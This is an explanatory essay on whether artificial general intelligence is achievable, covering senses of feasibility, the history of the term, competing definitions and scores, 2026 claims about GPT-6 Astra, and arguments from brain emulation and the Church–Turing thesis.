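# Is artificial general intelligence achievable? The evidence from biology and computation

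## What it means to ask whether AGI is achievable

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can handle the broad range of cognitive tasks that humans can. A chess program is not general because it can only play chess, even if it beats every human at it. Researchers do not agree on an exact definition of AGI, and they have argued since the first electronic computers about whether it can be built. Their answers range from "never" to "it already exists", both because they interpret the evidence differently and because they mean different things by "achievable".

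### Four senses of "achievable"

AGI is possible in principle if no law of logic, mathematics or physics rules it out. It is feasible in practice if people could build it with the time, energy, data and computation they could obtain. A narrower question is whether today's methods would suffice, given enough money and effort, or whether AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made. People may also be asking whether AGI is near, meaning that it will arrive within a stated period such as twenty years.

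Crewed travel to another star shows how far the answers can differ. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is about 4.2 light years away. No law of physics forbids the trip, and a ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would need about 42 years. Feasibility is harder to judge. A ship of a thousand tonnes at that speed has a kinetic energy of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(10^6\ \text{kg})\,(3\times10^7\ \text{m/s})^2 = 4.5\times10^{20}\ \text{joules},$$

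roughly three quarters of the energy that humanity now uses in a year, before any allowance for waste or for stopping at the far end. A much richer civilisation might pay that price. For today's method, the chemical rocket, the answer is a flat no. Its exhaust leaves at about 4.5 km/s, and by the rocket equation the fuelled ship would have to outweigh the empty one by a factor of $e^{30000/4.5}$, a number with nearly 2,900 digits. Nor does anyone have a launch date. One person can call interstellar travel possible and another call it hopeless, and both can be right.

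If AGI is near, it must be feasible, and if it is feasible, it must be possible in principle, but the reverse doesn't follow in either case. Whether today's methods are adequate is less closely tied to when AGI will arrive. A new invention could bring AGI soon even if present methods fail, and people could have adequate methods and not use them. The philosopher David Chalmers allows for the second case in *The Singularity* (2010) by qualifying his forecasts with the phrase "absent defeaters", where a defeater is a disaster, a lack of will or an act of prevention that stops people from using an ability they have.

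### Computers, training and natural selection

An algorithm, such as long multiplication, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out without understanding their purpose. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing gave the idea its standard mathematical form, now called a Turing machine. The machine has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, a rule specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure.

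Real computers work on the same plan. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) compared them to a human clerk with a book of rules and a supply of paper. The machine's store replaces the paper and the rule book, an executive unit does the individual operations, and a control makes sure they happen in the right order. Such machines are also universal, meaning that any one of them can mimic any other digital machine, though perhaps more slowly, if it has enough storage and is programmed with a description of that machine.

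A problem can be solvable in principle but infeasible because solving it would take too long. Suppose a problem involves 300 yes-or-no choices and can only be solved by trying every combination. There are $2^{300}$ combinations, or about $2\times10^{90}$. A computer that had checked a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have checked about $4\times10^{35}$. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it is solvable in principle but the resources it needs grow impractically fast as it gets larger. A problem with a huge number of combinations may still be tractable, since a clever algorithm may avoid checking most of them.

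Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. A machine that runs at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s for a day performs about $8.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP. Researchers usually estimate the computation needed to run a mind in FLOP/s and the computation needed to produce one in FLOP.

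Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their behaviour line by line. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve. In the commonest kind of training, engineers supply many examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with a desired output $y_i$. For a language model the input is a stretch of text and the output is the word or word-fragment that comes next. A loss function $\ell$ measures how far the network's answer $f(x_i)$ falls from the desired one, and training looks for weights that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

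$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big).$$

The search works by small corrections to each weight. The computer works out whether a slight increase in the weight would raise or lower the average loss, nudges the weight in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The training examples cannot guarantee success on every new case. The standard guarantees require new cases to come from the same distribution as the examples, meaning that each possible case has the same probability in both. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, rest much of their case against AGI on that condition.

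Natural selection also produces complicated abilities that nobody wrote down. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others, so their traits spread. The process has no foresight, so it cannot favour a change because it will be useful later. Turing suggested writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then teaching it, and he expected the first attempts to be poor. He compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this would go faster than evolution had, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy, whereas evolution depends on a helpful mutation arising by chance. One of the central disputes about AGI is still whether the billions of years evolution took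 are a fair guide to how hard AGI would be to engineer.

### From "Can machines think?" to "AGI"

The modern debate usually starts with Turing's 1950 paper. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part.

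Turing asked whether "imaginable computers" could do well in the imitation game, not whether the computers of 1950 could. He separately conjectured that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about $10^9$ binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes. The machine then running at Manchester held about 165,000 digits, but Turing expected programming to be the main difficulty. Based on his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, he estimated that sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded.

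*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), the founding document of AI as a field, combines the senses that Turing kept apart. It starts from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can "in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. McCarthy and his colleagues also thought that ten people working for two months in the summer of 1956 could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems they listed, which included language, abstraction and self-improvement. Like Turing, they saw the lack of good programs as a bigger obstacle than the lack of computing power. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in an essay on the field's origins, reports general agreement that McCarthy coined the phrase "artificial intelligence" in this proposal.

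Over the following decades the phrase came to cover chess programs, spam filters and many other narrow systems, and people still pursuing the original aim began to want another name for it. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper on the danger of new arms races, written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. The paper defines advanced AGI as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud added that they need not be conscious.

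Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and other researchers invented the term again. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful AI with broad abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", which he knew would cause offence. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". The researchers Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky also joined the discussion, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). The group learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

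Goertzel was never entirely happy with the term "artificial general intelligence". He points out that no real system is totally general, because each will be better at some kinds of problems than others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what "intelligence" means outside abstract mathematics.

### Which evidence bears on which question

An existence proof is a single real case showing that a thing can exist. Birds were an existence proof of heavier-than-air flight, but nobody could have predicted from them that the Wright brothers would succeed in 1903. The human brain is likewise an existence proof of general intelligence. It bears on whether AGI is possible in principle (though critics deny that a machine could do whatever a brain does), but not on when AGI might be built. A sound proof of impossibility would settle all four questions, because if the answer to the first is no, the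 answer to the other three must also be no.

Most of the evidence falls between these extremes and bears on one or two of the questions.

| Kind of evidence | Questions it mainly bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from mathematics and physics | Possible in principle; feasible in practice, where the argument counts the steps a method needs | Whether the assumptions fit real brains and real machines |
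| The history of life | Feasible in practice | Whether engineers face the same search that evolution did |
| Estimates of computation | Feasible in practice; near | Whether anyone will find the right program for the hardware |
| Simulated brains and simulated evolution | Feasible in practice | Whether results from small systems hold at full scale |
| The record of present AI systems | Feasible with today's methods; near | Whether the tests measure general ability, and whether present failures will last |
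| Expert opinion | Near | Whether the experts are any good at forecasting |

### Five positions

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make the most sweeping denial. They hold that no machine will ever achieve AGI because mathematics cannot adequately model the complex systems that produce human intelligence. They do not deny that a computer could simulate a brain if someone supplied the equations and the starting conditions, but they think no one can ever obtain these. So although they call their claim "modal and universal", which sounds like a "no" to the first question, in the terms used here they are arguing that AGI is permanently infeasible more than that the idea of a thinking machine is contradictory.

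A second group accepts that AGI is possible in principle but denies that people can build it. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, offers a formal proof that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable.

Others think AGI is both possible and feasible. *Nanotechnology and International Security* relates that the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power in 1988 and concluded that computers would match human brains at equal cost within a few decades. Chalmers also considers AGI feasible, though not necessarily soon. By "before long" he meant within centuries. He wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

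Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an executive and researcher at Google, and Peter Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that four academics writing in *Nature* have since reached a similar conclusion.

The last position is to reject the question as posed. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that human intelligence is itself specialised, so "general intelligence" describes nothing real. Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, calls AGI a convenient fiction in NYU's *AGI's ETA*. Even if the term does describe something real, its definitions conflict. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, the science writer George Musser observed in *AI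 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while machines still lacked essential faculties by others.

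## Definitions of general intelligence and the verdicts they give

Two people can agree about everything a machine did and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they define AGI differently. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the best-known definitions by what each treats as an achievement: success at tasks, human labour replaced, a place on a scale, a full set of mental abilities, or speed of learning. A system can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

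### Passing for human

Turing's imitation game is the oldest test, and language models now pass it. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* comment excerpted by Briefly, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) cite a March 2025 test of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Judges took the model for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the real humans as human. Turing had predicted that machines would deceive the interrogator only about 30% of the time.

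The game is attractive because the interrogator may bring up anything, from sonnets to arithmetic, which soon exposes a narrow program. But a few minutes of typing won't show whether a machine could learn a trade over several months. The result also depends heavily on the judge's skill, and a machine can lose by being too good, because one that multiplies ten-digit numbers instantly is obviously not a person.

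### Reward across every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without mentioning humans at all. Roughly, they treat it as the ability to reach goals in many different surroundings, and they turn that idea into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action based on everything the agent has seen and done so far. An environment $\mu$ is anything that returns an observation and a reward after each action, such as a board game or a simulated stock market, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. The factor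 $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, so an environment with a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-digit program has a weight of about a millionth. The agent's intelligence, $\Upsilon$, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards across all environments in $E$.

Nobody can calculate this number exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms and, worse, its weights depend on $K$, which no program can compute. Suppose such a program existed and was a thousand digits long. Someone could then write a slightly longer program that goes through the environments in order, stops at the first one whose $K$ is above a million, and simulates it. That program would be far shorter than a million digits, but the shortest program that simulates this environment must be longer than a million digits. So the thousand-digit program can't exist.

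Researchers can still approximate the idea by testing agents on a large sample of computer-generated environments. But the weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The formula ranks agents, at least in theory, but it doesn't specify a value of $\Upsilon$ at which an agent counts as AGI.

### Speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet objected to judging intelligence by skill, because a developer can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by giving it enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it already knows, plus a little experience, into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. If one student can hold a conversation in Finnish after 100 hours of lessons and another needs 1,000 hours to reach the same level, they will do equally well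 on a final Finnish test, but the faster learner will score higher on Chollet's measure.

The ARC-AGI tests put this into practice with puzzles that people find easy and solvers cannot memorise in advance. Aguilera Briones reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved only 24% of the hidden puzzles in the second version. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, places the system in unfamiliar games without instructions and counts how many actions it needs. Critics reply that these tests may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle, which is only part of general intelligence.

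### Paid work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). This definition is about work, which matters to almost everyone, whatever they think about minds. It also covers more than cognitive tasks if "work" includes plumbing and nursing.

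Economic value is an odd measure of intelligence. What counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, as Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney told Information Age. A machine could put people out of work because it is cheap, even if it matches very little of human thought. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as AI able to generate $100 billion in profit, and they object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

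### Levels of breadth and performance

*Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes rating AI systems by how many kinds of task they can handle and, separately, by how well they handle them compared with people. General systems range from "emerging" (roughly matching an unskilled person) through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (the 90th percentile) and "virtuoso" (the 99th) to "superhuman". The paper grades autonomy on a separate scale, so a system that only answers questions can still rank highly.

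The researchers rated the language models of the time as "emerging AGI". No public system had reached the competent level, which they considered closest to what people usually mean by AGI. The scale shows why two people can misunderstand each other when one uses "AGI" to mean breadth and the other uses it to mean excellence. The researchers described what a good set of test tasks would look like but didn't supply one, so anyone who wants to place a new system on the scale has to choose the tasks.

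### A score out of one hundred

Hendrycks and colleagues went furthest towards an actual test. They define an AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which mental test scores rise and fall together. They divide the abilities into ten domains worth ten points each.

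| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From decoding words to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | New problems that habit cannot solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
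| Long-term memory storage | Learning lasting new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, so the score does not directly measure the systems of late 2026.

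GPT-5's most striking score is a zero for storing long-term memories. It could keep a great deal of text in view during one conversation but retained none of it afterward. Developers compensate for this inability to form lasting memories with a very large working memory or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of substitution a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience.

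A total can hide such a gap. By their own account, a system could score 90 with nothing for memory storage and still be crippled by amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore looks at what happens under different ways of averaging. If $s_i$ is the share of the points that a system earns in domain $i$, the family of averages is

$$\text{AGI}_p=\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

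With $p=1$ this is the ordinary average, and strength in one domain can fully offset weakness in another. Lower values of $p$ make weak domains count for more. With the figures in the table, $p=\tfrac12$ lowers GPT-5's score from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As $p$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores together, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. The psychology of human test scores doesn't settle which $p$ is right for a machine. Weighting the ten domains equally is also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues concede, and the domains leave out physical skills.

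### Is "general" a mistake?

Yann LeCun's complaint that "general intelligence" describes nothing real applies to all of these definitions. The Decoder reported that he called the idea "complete BS" on a podcast. In a later exchange quoted in *AI titans Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun clash*, he narrowed his complaint to the use of "general" to mean "human-level", because he considers humans "extremely specialised".

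All possible human brains together could embody only a tiny fraction of the rules for sorting even small pictures into two piles. A picture made of 100 black or white pixels can take $2^{100}$ forms, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, so there are $2^{2^{100}}$ different rules for sorting those pictures. A human brain has about $10^{14}$ connections between its neurons. Even if each could store 32 bits, there would be at most $2^{3.2\times10^{15}}$ distinguishable brains, far fewer than the number of rules. People are good at the small set of problems that resemble the ones their ancestors and teachers met.

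Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and argued that brains are approximate Turing machines. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a laptop is also an approximate Turing machine and nobody considers a new laptop generally intelligent. A better reply is that nearly all of those sorting rules are patternless lists that nobody would want to learn. When people call human intelligence general, they are comparing a person who can cook, argue, navigate and learn chemistry with a chess program. That contrast holds even if humans are specialists by the standard of all possible problems. LeCun's argument is therefore a good objection to the word "general", but it gives much less reason to doubt that a machine with human breadth can be built.

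Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes the complaint formal. To call a system $A$ an AGI is to leave the sentence unfinished, on this view, until the speaker names a family of tasks, a probability distribution $\mu$ over those tasks, a measure of performance $\Pi$, and a budget $B$ of computation, memory, training examples, time and outside tools. The generality of $A$ is then its expected performance on a task $\tau$ drawn at random:

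$$\mathcal{G}_{\mu}(A;B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}\big[\Pi(\tau,A;B)\big].$$

A system that scored 95% on legal questions and 40% on reading floor plans would have a generality of 89.5% if nine tasks in ten were legal questions. The same system's generality would be 45.5% if nine in ten were floor plans.

The usual one-line definitions leave these blanks unfilled. "Human-level" doesn't specify which humans, doing what, with which tools. "Able to solve any problem" is worse because it includes problems no algorithm can solve, such as deciding for every possible program whether it will ever stop. If the speaker limits the problems to solvable ones, that limit determines what counts as general intelligence. "Able to learn anything" runs into the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems.

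Majumdar then proves that a tiny change in the distribution of tasks can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. This is mostly because the definition uses a pass mark. Suppose AGI requires success on 99% of tasks and a system succeeds on exactly 99%. If a thousandth of the probability shifts from tasks it can do to tasks it can't, the system no longer qualifies, although its average success rate has only fallen to 98.9%. In general, if performance runs from 0 to 1 and no set of tasks gains or loses more than $\varepsilon$ in probability, the average cannot change by more than $\varepsilon$.

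A further theorem rules out any computable procedure that correctly certifies AGI in every case. The same limit applies to much simpler properties, such as whether a program sorts lists correctly, yet engineers can still test particular programs and sometimes prove them correct. Majumdar concludes that absolute claims about AGI are undefined, not false. This is a fair criticism of slogans, but it is much less damaging to Hendrycks and colleagues, who specify their tasks and weights, though they say little about the budget.

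### One model, many verdicts

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), published on 10 September, points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

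The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) gives Brockman a little more credit, reporting that he was using OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". But that phrase is not a test, and Johnson asks: which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools? According to Huxiu, Brockman also told reporters that the term AGI no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

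Huang had a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips it used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. He had also said on a podcast in March that AGI "has already been achieved" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). According to *Jensen Huang Says We've Achieved AGI* (2026), that claim relied on a narrow definition about running a hypothetical billion-dollar company. His commercial interest and his earlier claim are good reasons to ask what he meant, though they don't make him wrong about Astra.

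The AGI Society, an organisation of researchers in the field, compared Astra's published results with tests proposed over the decades. It relied on evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks for a creation that the machine's designers cannot account for by its design. It noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several other proposed dimensions. It also asked which system is the candidate for general intelligence, a question most definitions ignore. The question matters because abilities spread over several systems do not automatically belong to any one of them. For example, within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then formalised and verified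 it.

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* judged that Astra met the criteria the consultancy had published in August 2025. The first stage in those criteria, "competent AGI", is defined as software that learns, collaborates and builds tools within a specific domain and under close supervision. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who had helped to write the Hendrycks definition, disagreed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but denied that success on ARC-AGI proves AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks, with success on at least eight as strong evidence of generality.

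Blaise Agüera y Arcas would have said years earlier that AI had reached general intelligence. He told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, so the first large language models could be general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He considers predicting the next word special because doing it well requires so much knowledge of the world, and because there is no fixed limit to what people can ask of a model that has mastered language. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argues instead that a truly intelligent system would learn better than humans from much less reading, whereas current models take in most of the internet.

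The table below compares the main verdicts. The middle column draws largely on Aguilera Briones, who scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025.

| Definition | Systems of 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended language ability (Agüera y Arcas, in Musser) | Yes | Yes |
| Turing's imitation game | Yes | Yes, if earlier GPT results carry over (AGI Society) |
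| "Competent AGI" (Forrester) | Not yet | Yes, barely |
| Efficient learning (Chollet) | No | Very strong on ARC-AGI-3, but the test's makers do not claim AGI |
| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Levels of AGI (DeepMind) | "Emerging" | Depends on the tasks chosen |
| Ten domains of a well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No: GPT-5 scored 57% | Open, with lasting memory the main doubt |
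| Reward in all environments (Legg and Hutter) | No threshold | No threshold |
| Solving every problem | No | No, and no machine could |

Whether Astra meets the economic definition is still unclear because there is little direct evidence. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. Astra's memory is also in doubt. It invented useful notation while playing unfamiliar games, but Huxiu reports that it could not carry the notation over to later tasks, and Forrester says its learning "dies with the run".

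### "Never" and "already"

Most of the disagreement in the table would remain even if everyone had perfect information about Astra. People who say that AGI is impossible tend to use a demanding definition, such as reproducing human cognition in all its flexibility, or coping with any situation that a person could. People who say it has arrived tend to use a lenient one, such as good performance on a wide range of office tasks. Both groups could be right under their own definitions, so they can easily argue about "AGI" without addressing each other's claims.

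A machine that could do every cognitive task a human can would also satisfy nearly all the weaker definitions of general intelligence, so proving that such a machine is possible would prove that those definitions can be met too. Proving that no machine could meet a lenient definition would also rule out meeting a strict one, but a proof against the strict definition would not rule out meeting the lenient one. For example, van Rooij and colleagues argue that human-level cognition is intractable to engineer. Their argument does not imply that software cannot replace most office workers, and a model that does most office work would not refute it.

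In a comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues argue that people should judge machines by the standards they apply to each other, and that "by reasonable standards" current systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous). They assume that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does. Using humans as the standard is a sensible way to rule out unfair tests, since no individual excels at everything. But *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a philosophy blog, objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as interchangeable. The second phrase is now associated with replacing workers and surpassing experts, and their argument does not show that current systems can do either.

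Definitions have also shifted over time, in different directions. Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini project, said that seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, according to The Decoder. He now points to abilities they lack, such as learning from experience. Goertzel told Musser that the human level is an arbitrary point on the way to something higher, and Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Forrester accuses independent critics of raising the standard in this way. Its own first stage of AGI requires only competence in a specific domain, which fits poorly with the word "general".

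### Does a vague border make the question empty?

Huxiu argues that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is itself evidence that it has not, because the dispute would have died down if a model had crossed the threshold. This argument would work if everyone were looking for the same thing. They may not be, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise, according to Aguilera Briones, and people who value different abilities may go on disagreeing however much evidence they share.

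Whether AGI is achievable is a real question even if the term is vague. In June 2026, the AI researcher Irving suggested a comparison with driving towards the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The Bay Area has no exact starting point on the motorway, but a driver coming from Los Angeles can tell that she started outside it, that she is getting closer, and that she is certainly there when she reaches the Golden Gate Bridge. Likewise, a chess program is clearly not an AGI, and a machine that could learn and do any intellectual job as well as the people now doing it clearly would be one, even if the cases in between have no agreed label.

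The comparison with the Bay Area is imperfect, because its proposed borders all lie around the same place, whereas a system could meet some definitions of AGI without meeting others. A large collection of narrow programs might take over most paid work without any one of them being general, and a machine that learns superbly might be too expensive to employ. Some evidence suggests that different abilities improve together. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies that found the capabilities of many AI systems to be highly correlated with the computation used to train them. But GPT-5 received full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories, so progress in one ability doesn't guarantee progress in the others.

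This vagueness therefore matters little when asking whether a machine could ever match the full range of human thought, because such a machine would clearly count as AGI. It matters a great deal when asking whether AGI is already here or in what year it will arrive, since a different definition can move the date by years or even put it in the past.

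## The brain as evidence that a machine could think, and the objection from Gödel

The simplest argument that AGI is possible starts from the fact that people already have general intelligence, and that their brains are physical objects. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. A human brain is a physical system that works according to the laws of physics.
2. Human brains produce general intelligence.
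3. A computer could simulate a physical system of this kind closely enough to reproduce what it does.
4. Therefore, a computer could produce general intelligence.

This argument is about what is possible in principle. It sets no limit on the computer's size or running time and doesn't require anyone to know how to write the program. General intelligence here means an ability, so a simulated brain counts as intelligent if it can hold the conversations, learn the trades and solve the problems that the original could.

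Chalmers gave a more ambitious version in 2010, arguing that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that an emulated brain would be a human-level AI. By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts obey laws, both individually and in how they interact, which seems to describe every other organ of the body. Emulating a brain means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. An emulation of a particular woman would have to talk and reason roughly as she does, but it would not have to predict what she will say at noon next Tuesday.

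Because Chalmers includes the capacity to emulate a brain, he is also claiming that emulation is feasible. His first reason is that a computer can emulate any machine by simulating its smallest physical processes closely enough, but this supports only the claim that emulation is possible in principle. His second is that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machinery, with no apparent limit. Landgrebe and Smith reject this extrapolation because they think nobody can ever obtain the necessary equations.

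Someone could also deny that the brain is a machine. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism, the view that consciousness is not physical, but he sees little evidence that a non-physical mind alters what neurons do in ways no machine could copy. He does not consider the question entirely settled.

### Two theses about what computers can do

People often defend the premise about simulation by citing the Church–Turing thesis. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the thesis Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in 1936 concerns only what a person can work out by rote, not what brains or other physical systems do. In 1936, a "computer" was a clerk who did such work for a living.

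Turing based his case for the thesis on the limits of these clerks, who can take in only so many symbols at a glance and be in only so many distinct states of mind. A Turing machine can copy each of their steps. Other mathematicians defined rote calculation in quite different ways, and all their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same functions. This is strong evidence about clerks, but neurons are not obviously following written instructions. The philosopher Jack Copeland uses the name "Church–Turing fallacy" for the inference that, because the mind is a mechanism and the Church–Turing thesis is true, a computer must be able to simulate the mind. Piccinini, in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, finds what may be the earliest example in the work of John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer.

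The premise about simulation depends on a thesis about physics. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal computer that works by finite means. A simulation is perfect in this sense if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original.

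In a world of classical physics, an ordinary Turing machine could not simulate every finite physical system. A pendulum can hang at any of a continuous range of angles, and there are more of these than there are finite inputs to a Turing machine. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could simulate every finite physical system. It would do some tasks faster than any ordinary computer, but it would compute exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine.

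A brain simulation shouldn't need to be perfect. A weaker thesis, which Copeland and others name after Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram, is that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy. Neurons already operate amid random noise. If a simulation's errors were smaller than that noise, it would probably differ from the person no more than she might differ from one day to the next.

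Even this weaker thesis is an unproven conjecture about physics. Deutsch compares his own principle to the conservation of energy, which no single observation could refute but physicists would abandon if it contradicted a well-tested theory. He points out that people can build calculators only because the laws of physics happen to allow devices that add and multiply.

*The Church-Turing Thesis* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2019) describes several imaginary systems that would violate such theses. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics could start in a state that a computer can describe and then develop in a way that no computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether that starting state could occur in nature. István Németi and his colleagues imagine an observer flying into a rotating black hole while a computer runs on Earth. Gravity slows the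 observer's clock so much that the computer's endless future passes within a finite time for her, so she learns whether its program ever stops, which no Turing machine can determine for every program.

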